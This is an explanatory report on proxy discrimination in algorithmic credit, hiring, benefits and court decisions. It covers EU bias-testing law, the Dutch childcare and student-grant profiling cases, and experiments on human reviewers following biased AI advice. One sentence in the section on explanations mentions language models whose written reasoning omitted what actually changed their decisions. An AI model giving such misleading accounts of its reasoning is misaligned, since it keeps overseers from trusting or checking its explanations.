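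Using inferred race also weakens tests of proxy capacity. Suppose the estimates average 0.9 for members and 0.1 for non-members of a group that makes up half the population. A region that is 95% members will appear to be 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% members, so it will pass Sharma's test at $B = 19$. Sharma corrects for this by lowering the threshold to 0.86. The correction assumes that the estimates are equally good at every value of the feature, so it fails for ZIP codes, the best-known proxy, when the lender has used addresses to infer race. The North Carolina results suggest that it would be unreliable for neighbourhood income too.

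Even the inferred data may not reach the people who could act on them. Many US lenders show them only to a separate compliance team, because they fear that using race while building a model would count as disparate treatment. One engineer told Black and colleagues that if a model failed the test, its modellers would hear only that they had to change it, without seeing the analysis. Another lender gives its modellers a tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race. It limits how often they can run the tool, because someone who tried 150 versions of a model could work out demographic information indirectly.

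### What EU law permits for bias testing

EU data protection law gives extra protection to special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health and religion, but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, allowed developers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph with Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to developers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A bank that bought a credit model can therefore use such data to test it for bias.

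Any such use must be exceptional and strictly necessary. The organisation has to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. It must secure and pseudonymise the sensitive data, restrict and document access, and record why it needed the data. It may not let other parties see the data, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

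The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the use of sensitive data be necessary. The EU's data protection authorities asked for strict necessity in January, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the Council and Parliament both insisted on it. The campaign group EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) still argues that the law weakens or complicates the safeguards for sensitive data. The listed conditions have not changed, so the main new risk is that many more organisations may now hold such data.

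Some of the conditions also make testing harder. The ban on access by other parties appears to prevent an employer from sending applicants' ethnicity to the software's developer or an outside auditor. If the employer deletes the data after fixing a bias, it will need to collect them again to check whether the bias has returned. Article 4a also doesn't oblige applicants to state their ethnicity, and those who choose to may differ from the rest.

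No one has to use the wider permission. Developers of high-risk systems must look for and correct bias, but the Omnibus postponed that duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and essential services.

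## How opacity and absent human review keep proxies hidden

Testing for a proxy requires either the ability to run the model or a large set of decisions that records each person's group. A rejected applicant has neither, and the loan officer handling the file often doesn't either. A proxy can therefore stay in use unnoticed for years.

### Three kinds of opacity

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm reaches its output. First, a company or government may keep the workings hidden, perhaps to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the system. Second, most people lack the technical knowledge to read the code. Third, a complex model can combine its many inputs in ways that match no human line of reasoning, so even its developer may be unable to explain a particular score.

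Each kind hides something different from each of the people involved in a decision.

| Person | Secrecy can hide | Lack of technical knowledge can hide | Complexity can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | That a model scored them, and on what data | What a published formula means for their own case | Which facts about them changed the result |
| Reviewer | Which features raised the score | That the score describes similar people in past records | Why two similar files have different scores |
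| Deployer | How the vendor trained the model | Which tests to ask the vendor for | Which combinations of inputs act as a proxy |
| Regulator | Anything the organisation does not hand over | Whether the documents answer its questions | How the model will treat a new case until someone runs it |

The remedies for these kinds of opacity also differ. Publishing the code ends secrecy, but it doesn't help people who cannot read it, and with a complex model it may not help experts much either. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) point out that nobody can work out what an algorithm will do just by reading its code, and that someone has to run it. A short list of criteria and points is an exception. The deployer can know as little as the applicant, and Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that indirect discrimination can remain hidden from the organisation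 responsible for it.

### Explanations that leave out the group

Suppose the bank does explain its refusals, and tells an applicant that her postcode and short work history lowered her score. The explanation does not mention that most people in her postcode belong to her ethnic group, or that women more often have short work histories because they took time off to raise children. It lists only the model's inputs, which do not include her ethnicity or sex. This differs from the case of the language models whose written reasoning left out what had changed their decisions, because the bank's explanation is accurate.

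Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, describe the problem formally. For them, an explanation $XP$ is a set of an applicant's features that guarantees the decision. Anyone else with those features gets the same result, whatever the rest of their application contains. If $x$ is the applicant and $\Delta$ is the model, then

$$XP \subseteq x \quad \text{and} \quad \forall x'\,\big(XP \subseteq x' \Rightarrow \Delta(x') = \Delta(x)\big)$$

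The set must also be minimal, meaning that removing any feature breaks the guarantee. A program can find such a set by starting with the whole application and removing one feature at a time. It puts a feature back if the decision could change without it.

The example uses a simplified version of a well-known German credit dataset, with ten yes/no features. The model classifies a male applicant, Yahya, as a good credit risk. The explanation for this decision includes his age, his savings, the length of his last credit, the purpose of the loan (a car) and his marital status (single), but not his sex. However, the dataset contains no single women who wanted a loan for a car, so everyone in the data who fits the explanation is a man.

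Sonna and Grastien call an explanation a factor of proxy discrimination if it leaves out the protected characteristic $p$ but still implies its value $\nu$, given background knowledge $K$ about which people exist:

$$p \notin \mathrm{vars}(XP) \quad \text{and} \quad K, XP \models (p = \nu)$$

Yahya received a favourable decision, so the proxy in his explanation did not harm him. Sonna and Grastien then ask whether women with equivalent qualities get the same result. They find a matching explanation for women, with the same age, savings and credit length but a different marital status, and the model also classifies those women as good risks. They conclude that Yahya's decision was fair, even though his explanation was a proxy for being male. That conclusion depends on a human judgement that age and savings mean the same thing for both sexes, while marital status and loan purpose do not.

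They also prove that when a perfect proxy exists, two models can make identical decisions about every real person, even though one passes and the other fails an audit that changes one feature at a time. For example, changing only Yahya's sex produces a single woman who wants a car loan, and there is no such person in the data. A developer could set the model's decision for her to anything without affecting a real applicant.

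The definition is seriously limited because it catches only perfect proxies. If the data contained one single woman who wanted a car loan and otherwise matched Yahya's explanation, that explanation would no longer imply that he is a man, and it would count as innocent even if 99 of the 100 people it covered were men. Few postcodes or surnames identify a group that exactly. A decision can also have several minimal explanations, depending on the order in which the program tries to remove features. An organisation that has to give only one could choose the one that sounds most neutral.

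### Why single files do not reveal a pattern

Suppose a lender refuses 40% of applicants from a protected group and 30% of everyone else. No single file can reveal that gap. The number of decisions needed from each group to detect it is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.45}{0.01} \approx 353$$

$p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two refusal rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. Detecting a gap half as large, 35% against 30%, would take almost 1,400 decisions per group.

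If one applicant in ten belongs to the protected group, the calculation requires about 2,070 files, some 207 of them from the group. A loan officer who sees 20 files a week would need two years to see that many, and would also have to know each applicant's group and keep a tally. Impressions from a few files are nearly useless. Among ten applicants from each group, there is a 40% chance that the protected group has no more refusals than the other.

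Many reviewers see only the cases that software has flagged, so they cannot compare them with the cases it let through. Without that comparison, a reviewer who finds that 30 of 100 flagged files come from immigrant families cannot tell whether immigrants make up 30% of claimants, in which case the share could be fair, or 5%, which would suggest that something is badly wrong. An applicant sees only one decision, but usually has to show a pattern across a group before a court will ask the organisation to justify itself.

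### What is lost when nobody intervenes

People who handle cases can produce evidence of a problem without looking for one. A loan officer may have to write down a reason for each refusal, and staff may complain to their manager if they keep turning away people who look like good customers. Overrides are especially useful, and Kleinberg and colleagues note that a well-kept record can show exactly when a person overruled the algorithm. If officers overturn 20% of the software's refusals in one postcode and 4% elsewhere, their manager has good reason to examine how the software treats that postcode, even without knowing anyone's ethnicity. When a website refuses people automatically, there are no officers' notes, staff complaints or overrides to examine.

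A model also repeats the same mistake with everyone. At a bank with 50 loan officers who each decide 200 applications a year, five officers who mark down a certain postcode would handle 1,000 of the 10,000 applications, and their refusal rates for that postcode would differ from their colleagues'. If one model that marks down the postcode replaced all 50 officers, it would affect every applicant from there, and the bank would have no other decision-makers to compare it with.

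Written reasons are weaker evidence than they look, though. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research in which people did not know why they had made a choice and came up with a reason afterwards. Reviewers also can't object to the reason a case was flagged if nobody tells them what it was, as happened in the Netherlands.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of about 583,000 households. In 2013 the benefits office of the tax administration began using a "risk classification model" to choose which claims staff should check. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its findings in July 2020 in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

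The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect claims. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery, and gave each claim a score between 0 and 1. Each month staff received the 100 highest-scoring claims. Selection could delay payment, and the office usually asked the parents for documents.

One of the indicators was whether the claimant had Dutch citizenship. The director of the benefits office told investigators that lacking it raised the risk score but was never enough on its own to produce a high one. Foreign parents can claim the benefit if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, so lawful residence is relevant to whether a claim is correct, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The authority concluded that the office had not needed to use nationality in this way and had discriminated by doing so.

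The model received citizenship as an input, so this was close to direct discrimination by nationality. Citizenship is also a proxy for ethnic origin, which the model did not receive. When Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) called the practice racial profiling, the government replied that the model had processed no data on race or ethnicity. Amnesty answered that scoring people by citizenship still amounted to ethnic discrimination.

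Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports that people of foreign descent had 8.39 times the odds of being selected by the model that other claimants had in 2014, and 5.74 times in 2018. Odds are the chance of being selected divided by the chance of not being selected. If the model had selected 1% of other claimants in 2018, it would have selected about 5.5% of those of foreign descent. The reported odds do not isolate the effect of the citizenship indicator, since other indicators may also have acted as proxies.

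The staff who checked flagged claims could not see which indicators had produced a score, and the tax administration told the authority that these staff did not know why the system had selected a case. But they could see the claimant's nationality on their screens, so a reviewer might know that a parent was Turkish without knowing that the model had counted her lack of Dutch citizenship against her.

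The parents knew even less. According to Amnesty International, the office did not tell them that an algorithm had selected them, and often did not answer when they asked which document was missing or wrong. Staff could label parents as fraudsters over small errors, such as a missing signature. If a parent with that label had to repay more than €3,000, the office automatically added a finding of deliberate intent or gross negligence, which nobody verified. The parent then lost the right to repay in instalments. Poorer families received larger benefits and so were more likely to exceed the limit. Because ethnic minorities are over-represented among poorer families, the limit also discriminated against them indirectly.

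The model was only part of the scandal. At 100 claims a month, it would have sent staff about 1,200 a year, while the wider policy harmed tens of thousands of parents. Having humans make decisions did not in itself protect claimants, because officials also used nationality without the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 claimants who had it.

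### How the use of nationality came to light

The first warnings came from people who dealt with many families at once, since a single family would have seen only its own letter. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reports that a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax administration was keeping a spreadsheet of parents' second nationalities. A nursery in Almere raised the alarm after half of its parents, almost all of them of foreign origin, lost their benefit.

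The data protection authority received tips about dual nationality in April and July 2017. The tax administration then wrote that it held no data on the dual nationality of Dutch claimants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office admitted that this statement was partly wrong and incomplete. Investigators visited the office that month and found a record that listed a person as both Dutch and Turkish. They also obtained documents on the risk model and widened their inquiry to other uses of nationality.

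The authority published its findings more than three years after the first tip and seven years after the model came into use. The state secretary for finance confirmed in Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) that she accepted its conclusions. By then the government had resigned over the wider scandal.

### A simple profile for student grants

Even a simple system can discriminate unnoticed. DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants, gave more money to students who lived away from their parents, and it checked for students who only pretended to have moved out. Its risk profile used three criteria, giving higher risk scores to students who were younger, in vocational education, or living near their parents. The profile did not include nationality or ethnicity, and it could be explained on one page.

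Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) describes DUO's algorithm as discriminatory and criticises the lack of proactive oversight. The discrimination was indirect because the criteria applied to everyone but led DUO to check students with a migration background more often.

Small differences between groups compound in such a profile. Suppose an agency checks every student who meets all three criteria. If each criterion applies to 50% of one group and 40% of another, independently of the others, the agency checks 12.5% of the first group and 6.4% of the second. Reading the criteria would not reveal that the first group is almost twice as likely to be checked. Someone would have to compare selection rates by origin, which requires data the profile does not use.

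Some of the criteria are also easier to defend than others. A student who registers at an address around the corner from home might give an inspector some reason to investigate. Attending a vocational college is less obviously a sign of fraud, and an agency would need evidence from unbiased checks to show that it is one.

In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, citing the risk of discrimination.

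### Whether algorithms are easier to audit than people

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that using algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. A manager accused of rejecting women may lie or not know what influenced the decision. An auditor can rerun an algorithm with a different name on the application as often as necessary, which nobody can do with the manager's judgement.

They also distinguish the "screener", which scores applicants, from the "trainer", which uses past data to produce the screener. Someone has to specify for the trainer which outcome to predict, which inputs to consider and which past cases to learn from. If the resulting model selects few women, an auditor can examine how much of the gap comes from each choice, or whether the gap reflects disadvantages that arose before anyone applied. By contrast, an employer who relies on managers' instincts may never have written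 down what counts as a good salesperson.

The Dutch childcare case partly supports them. Investigators obtained eight scorecards, which listed the model's indicators, including citizenship, and the points for each. They could not have obtained an equally precise record of how the staff reasoned.

However, parents could not have done what the authority did. It needed legal powers to get the scorecards, and its wider investigation involved two site visits and four written demands for information. The scorecards also went back only to March 2016, so for the first three years of the model's use the authority had to rely on the tax administration's own statement that citizenship had been an indicator since 2013. If the administration had denied this, as it had denied selecting people by nationality in 2017, those years would have been much harder to investigate.

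Kleinberg and colleagues accept that the advantage depends on access. They want the law to require organisations to store every component of an algorithm, including its training data, and make it available for examination and experiment. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. The Chicago Booth business school reports that they expect objections over the cost of storing so much data and the exposure of trade secrets. A regulator could at least partly address the concern about trade secrets by inspecting a model without publishing it.

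The Dutch cases suggest that, besides the current model and its training data, an auditor needs each earlier version, the decisions made with it, and some way of knowing which group people belong to. Without group data, an auditor could rerun DUO's profile and still not learn which groups it disadvantaged. An employer that rents a language model over the internet can keep its prompts and the model's answers, but usually not the model itself, which the developer may have withdrawn by the time a rejected applicant's case reaches court.

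## What human reviewers do with discriminatory recommendations

A biased recommendation harms an applicant only if the final decision follows it, and a person often makes that decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that only 21% of companies reject job applicants without human review. The reviewer can correct the bias, pass it on or add to it.

Automation bias is one reason reviewers accept discriminatory recommendations. It includes both acting on wrong advice and failing to act because the system raised no alarm. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts it with algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even when the evidence favours the algorithm. The same reviewer can show both tendencies, depending on whom the advice concerns. In selective adherence, people follow a system's advice more readily when it matches their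 stereotypes or preferences. A loan officer who distrusts immigrants might immediately accept a recommendation to decline an immigrant's application, but look for reasons to overrule the same recommendation for anyone else.

Suppose a model recommends 42 of 100 applicants from group $a$ and 60 of 100 from group $b$, although the groups are equally qualified. The gap in the final decisions depends on what the reviewers do.

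| What the reviewers do | Approved, group $a$ | Approved, group $b$ | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every recommendation | 42 | 60 | 0.70 |
| Also approve 12 people in group $a$ whom the model rejected | 54 | 60 | 0.90 |
| Reject 6 people in group $a$ whom the model recommended | 36 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Reverse a quarter of all recommendations at random | 46 | 55 | 0.84 |

The reviewers in the last row have noticed no bias at all. If reviewers reverse a share $e$ of the recommendations in each group at random, a gap of $g$ between the approval rates becomes

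$$g' = (1-2e)\,g$$

When $e$ is a quarter, the gap falls from 18 percentage points to 9. The ratio then passes the four-fifths rule, but about 25 recommended applicants lose their places for no reason. A better ratio alone therefore does not show that reviewers recognise discrimination. To judge whether they do, it helps to know who was qualified and what the same reviewers would have decided without the advice.

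### Résumé screening with simulated advice

Wilson and colleagues controlled both of these things. They recruited 575 people in the US through an online platform and got usable data from 528. In each scenario, participants saw a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). Other people had rated these four candidates' work histories as about equally good. The fifth candidate had experience in a different occupation, and choosing him suggested that the participant was not paying attention. All the candidates were men, and their names and memberships signalled their race.

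Each participant first chose without advice. They then saw simulated AI recommendations in three further scenarios, presented in random order, in which the advice was even-handed, moderately biased or severely biased. Moderately biased advice either favoured White candidates at the same rates as real résumé-ranking models, about three quarters of the time on average, or reversed those rates. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates of one race and neither candidate of the other.

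After exclusions, 1,526 scenarios remained. Because participants had to choose three of the four qualified candidates, every valid selection had a majority of one race. If $P$ is the share of scenarios in which most of the selected candidates were White, White candidates had a selection rate of $(1+P)/2$ and the other candidates had a rate of $(2-P)/2$. The table applies these formulas to the study's estimates for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

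| Advice | Scenarios with a White majority | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 0.99 |
| Even-handed | 48.8% | 0.98 |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 75.0% | 0.71 |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 90.4% | 0.58 |
| Moderate bias towards the other candidates | 25.0% | 0.71 |
| Severe bias towards the other candidates | 9.3% | 0.57 |

Under moderate bias, people's choices closely matched the advice, with no statistically significant difference. Under severe bias, they followed it slightly less closely, partly because the format made it impossible to choose three candidates from a race with only two. The results for low-status jobs were similar. Severe bias towards White candidates led to a White majority in 84.8% of scenarios, compared with 13.8% under severe bias in the other direction.

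Distrusting the advice did little to protect people from its influence. Even when people rated the advice as poor quality, severe bias against White candidates for high-status jobs made them 44.6% less likely to prefer those candidates. People who called the advice unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it contradicted those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people noticed the stereotypical bias more easily. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it is a reason not to rely on reviewers' own accounts of how much a system influences them.

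Some participants took an implicit association test before screening the résumés, and the others took it afterwards. In this test, people quickly sort words and pictures, and their reaction times indicate how strongly they associate a race with high or low status. Taking the test first raised the preference for Black candidates in high-status jobs by 13.0% and for Hispanic candidates by 12.7%. For Asian candidates, the main change was a 12.6% fall in the preference for them in low-status jobs.

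That is weaker support for bias training than it may appear. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but no individual comparison was, and people's test scores did not help predict their choices. The significant pattern also concerned which race people chose for which kind of job, not how closely they followed the advice.

The main result has limits too. When four candidates are about equally good, a recommendation is a convenient tie-breaker, and the employer loses nothing by following it. The experiment does not show whether people would accept a weak candidate over a clearly stronger one. Participants could not choose equal numbers from each race, and the researchers gave them about a minute for each qualified résumé to resemble real screening. They were paid a flat $8.65, and most were not experienced recruiters. Wilson and colleagues removed the 15% of original scenarios in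 which participants chose the candidate from the wrong occupation.

### Professionals who knew the advice could discriminate

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

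The applicants were real people who had earlier done two tasks. In one, they added numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received money that tripled and decided how much to return to the lender. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed, so unlike the résumé screeners, they had a financial reason to choose well.

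About a third of the professionals decided alone, a third had help from a "fair" AI and a third from a "generic" one. Both systems predicted performance from age, education, income and an interview score. The generic system also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. "Fair" meant only that the system did not receive gender or nationality, so income could still act as a proxy for either.

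Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, the advantage for women disappeared, but the bias by nationality remained. With the generic system, they discriminated against women and Italians. Its advice reversed the gender gap even though they knew that it took gender into account. Wilson and colleagues cite a smaller experiment with German and Turkish candidates in which people relied less on advice once they noticed that it was biased. Noticing the bias oneself seems to be more effective than a general warning, though the two experiments differed in other ways.

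In the study, people followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whichever system they had, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues. This figure reconciles two public summaries that appear to disagree about how much the professionals used the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) states that they "largely ignored AI advice", while its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) states that they were just as likely to follow a system whether or not it was fair.

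A reviewer who ignores the advice when choosing between two applicants will still agree with it about half the time, so an agreement rate of 55% means that the advice changed few choices. If the disagreements were random, $e$ would be 0.45 and only a tenth of the system's gap would reach the final decisions. "Largely ignored" is a fair description, and "just as likely" compares the two systems with each other. But the advice did have some effect, because applicants with a better grade from the AI were more likely to succeed even after the researchers controlled for applicants' characteristics.

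The evidence for selective adherence is less clear than the study's conclusion suggests. According to the conference abstract, professionals tended to endorse advice that aligned with their discriminatory preferences. But a banker who prefers German borrowers will often agree with a system that prefers them too, even without reading its advice. The full paper has a better test, which compares how strongly people's stated preferences affected their choices with and without AI. The effect was the same size in all three groups. The professionals kept their own biases when they used AI, but the AI did not give those biases extra force. (Gaudeul and colleagues do cite earlier studies in which people relied on AI selectively, when it supported what they already believed.)

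Ignoring the advice also did not make the professionals better at the task. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either system. In later interviews with 13 participants, people described themselves as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. Reviewers may therefore do little to resist a discriminatory system that seems profitable, even when they recognise the discrimination.

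### Checking debt claims against the documents

Reviewers have more evidence for judging a recommendation when they can check it against a document. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with debt cases from Los Angeles. A default judgment is a ruling for the creditor when the debtor does not respond. Los Angeles court staff spend an average of about four minutes per case checking whether the creditor has met the legal requirements. The study's assistant, built with GPT-4.1, checks seven requirements, such as whether the creditor sued in time, and cites the passages that support each recommendation.

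In a controlled experiment, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without the assistant and had up to ten minutes for each case. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time.

Students also relied on the assistant too much in some cases. Worledge and colleagues counted a case as over-reliance when the assistant was wrong, a student using it accepted the error, and a student without it judged the same requirement correctly. This happened on several requirements, but in few cases for each. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors. On one requirement, whether the creditor had asked for more than the original complaint allowed, student review slightly reduced accuracy. The assistant alone was right 93% of the time, students using it 91%,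 and unaided students 90%.

The researchers also tested for demographic bias by replacing the defendants' names in 155 cases with names that people associate with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white women and men. The assistant's average accuracy differed between groups by less than one percentage point, and a statistical test supported the conclusion that any true difference was below two points.

This comparison covered only the assistant, so it does not show whether students accepted wrong recommendations more readily against Black defendants than against white ones. Equal accuracy can also hide unequal harm. Suppose the assistant makes ten mistakes per 100 requirements for each group, but eight of the ten favour the creditor in one group and only two in the other. Accuracy is 90% for both, but one group faces four times as many mistakes that could cost its members money. Worledge and colleagues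 also note that addresses and transaction patterns could introduce bias that a test of names would miss.

### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Records from practice can show how experienced reviewers handle real workloads over months of use. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, from April 2023 to July 2025. For each job, an AI system proposed 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could examine this list before searching the database themselves, or skip it and search straight away. They then contacted an average of 23 candidates per job.

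The study reports the ratio between women's and men's rates of appearing on a list. It counts only as many of the AI's top candidates as the recruiter eventually contacted, so that the AI's list and the recruiter's are the same length.

| Candidates | Jobs | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|---|
| AI's top candidates | All | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters | AI list skipped | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters | AI list checked | 0.854 |
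| Of these, candidates from the AI list | AI list checked | 0.791 |
| Of these, candidates from later searches | AI list checked | 0.876 |

Recruiters thus contacted women and men at more nearly equal rates than the AI would have, and the combination of AI and human searching had the highest ratio. Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination achieves more than the separate contributions of the AI and the recruiters added together, because the recruiters' own searches also produced more balanced lists after they had looked at the AI's suggestions.

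That conclusion assumes that the jobs were otherwise similar, but recruiters chose which jobs to check the list for, often based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed. The jobs do seem to have differed. Before any recruiter intervened, the AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 in the jobs where recruiters checked the list, compared with 0.699 across all jobs. Some of the difference between 0.813 and 0.854 may therefore come from the kind of job. To find out how much, Jobindex would have to decide at random which jobs come with an AI list.

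The evidence that recruiters improved on the AI is stronger, because it does not depend on comparing different jobs. In the jobs where recruiters checked the AI's list, the ratio rose from 0.710 for the AI's top candidates to 0.791 for the candidates recruiters picked from the list. In these jobs, the ratio also rose with the attention candidates received, from 0.734 for all those recruiters viewed to 0.783 for those whose details they opened and 0.854 for those they contacted.

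The reason for this is less clear. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender from the search results, so recruiters could not simply count the women. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the AI may have learned a bias from earlier recruiters, who saw names and photos. Today's recruiters may judge the same CVs differently without this information. If so, hiding it helped them correct a bias that the model retained.

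The ratio is also limited because it compares candidates with everyone in the database, not with the people qualified for each job. A higher ratio may therefore only reflect a different mix of vacancies. Jobindex does not know whom the employers hired. Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers inferred many candidates' gender from their first names, but the trends were the same when they used only self-reported gender.

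### Judges and risk scores

Earlier research on reviewers focused on US courts, where judges receive risk scores but can usually disregard them. In a 2019 experiment, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict whether defendants would reoffend. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that participants who saw an algorithm's score predicted more accurately than those who did not. They also wrongly rated fewer defendants as high risk, both Black and white, but were still less accurate than the algorithm alone.

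*Do I Look Like a Criminal* (2020) describes Green and Chen's finding that people given a risk tool were more likely to predict higher risk for Black defendants. Presenting the advice differently can change the size of such a disparity without removing it. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) cites a related experiment in which participants saw the algorithm's advice presented in several ways and responded unevenly by race to every one. Whether judges would behave similarly matters more, because these participants faced no real defendants.

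Kentucky provided a test of how judges respond to recommendations. Since 1976 its courts have used a points system to predict whether defendants will miss a hearing or commit a crime before trial. *Who decides* (McKay, 2025) describes the version used from March 2011, which added, for example, one point for having no verified means of support and seven for a new charge while another case was pending. Judges saw only whether the total was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail.

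The economist Alex Albright compared defendants who scored 13, the highest moderate score, with those who scored 14 and received no recommendation. Decisions to release without money bail rose by 50% for defendants who scored 13 and did not change for those who scored 14. The judges had received the same risk categories before, so they had learned nothing new about the defendants.

In Albright's account, the recommendation changed the judges' incentives. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can see it when a judge detains someone who would have behaved well. With the recommendation in place, a judge who released a defendant could share the blame for a bad outcome with the legislature. Albright contrasts this with the usual assumption that advice works only by improving a judge's predictions.

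Albright found that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. In a hypothetical example, judges used to release 30 of 100 defendants in each group, and a new recommendation favours releasing all of them. If judges now release 50 white and 40 Black defendants, both groups are better off than before, but a gap of 10 percentage points has appeared. The gap comes entirely from judges following the same recommendation less often for Black defendants.

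Accounts of the reform's overall effect differ partly because they measure different outcomes. According to American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%, but full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. These figures include defendants who had to pay for their release, while Albright's 50% rise is in release without money bail for defendants near the cut-off. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), which reviews the same research, reports that the tool widened racial disparities and did not ultimately increase overall releases.

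Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than others with the same score. The defendants' age, employment and marital status also predicted when judges would depart from the recommendation based on the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the racial difference may reflect bias against an out-group. But judges can also see facts that the score omits, so cases with the same score may still differ.

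Later research offers little support for the fear that judges will simply obey an algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of risk scores in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed it 70% of the time, but they did not differ significantly from judges without it in how often they wrongly predicted or missed reoffending. This held across race and gender. In Virginia, the advice became less influential over time.

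However, a trial that finds no racial effect could easily have missed a small one. With 1,891 cases in two equal groups and an outcome that occurs about 30% of the time, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 percentage points. For a subgroup with a third of the cases, the difference would have to be about 10 points to have the same chance of detection. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a review of 21 articles that found little evidence of racially uneven effects from risk tools, but also found few high-quality studies.

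### Child-welfare workers and missing context

Human discretion reduced racial disparity at a Pennsylvania child-welfare office. Workers took calls about possible neglect, saw an algorithm's risk score and decided which reports to investigate. A 2022 study by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues found that the workers' decisions produced a smaller gap between Black and white children than the algorithm's scores would have. *Ghosting the Machine* quotes the study's explanation that workers made "holistic risk assessments" and adjusted for the algorithm's limitations.

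Workers can narrow the gap in investigation rates between groups by ignoring justified warnings about one group, which may leave some children in danger. An evaluation therefore also needs to measure what happens to the children afterwards.

*Better Together* (2025) reports a field experiment in which child-protection teams could see an algorithm's score for some children but not for others. The algorithm predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The researchers found that access to the tool reduced racial disparities in later harm among children with low scores. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, workers reduced a disparity in an algorithm's scores.

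### Why the results conflict

These studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot isolate a single cause, but the kind of task is a plausible one. A law student can look up the date of a last payment and find that the assistant is wrong, while a recruiter choosing between two good candidates has no equivalent fact to check and may treat the recommendation as the only difference between them. Wilson and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on wrong advice when tasks were easy.

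The number of available places matters too. Participants in the résumé experiment had to leave out one of four suitable candidates. Danish recruiters could contact 15 to 25 people for a job, so they could add a woman the AI had missed without necessarily removing a man. Reviewers deciding on the last interview or the last loan may find a bias harder to correct, because every correction means turning someone else down.

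Time pressure can make people rely on software more, according to studies that *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites. The Danish ratios also varied from month to month, which Kaya and Bogers think may reflect busy periods when recruiters had less time per job. But extra time helps only if reviewers use it, and a system that is usually right can discourage them from making the effort to notice its errors. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had a high-quality AI, a pattern that its author compares to falling asleep at the wheel.

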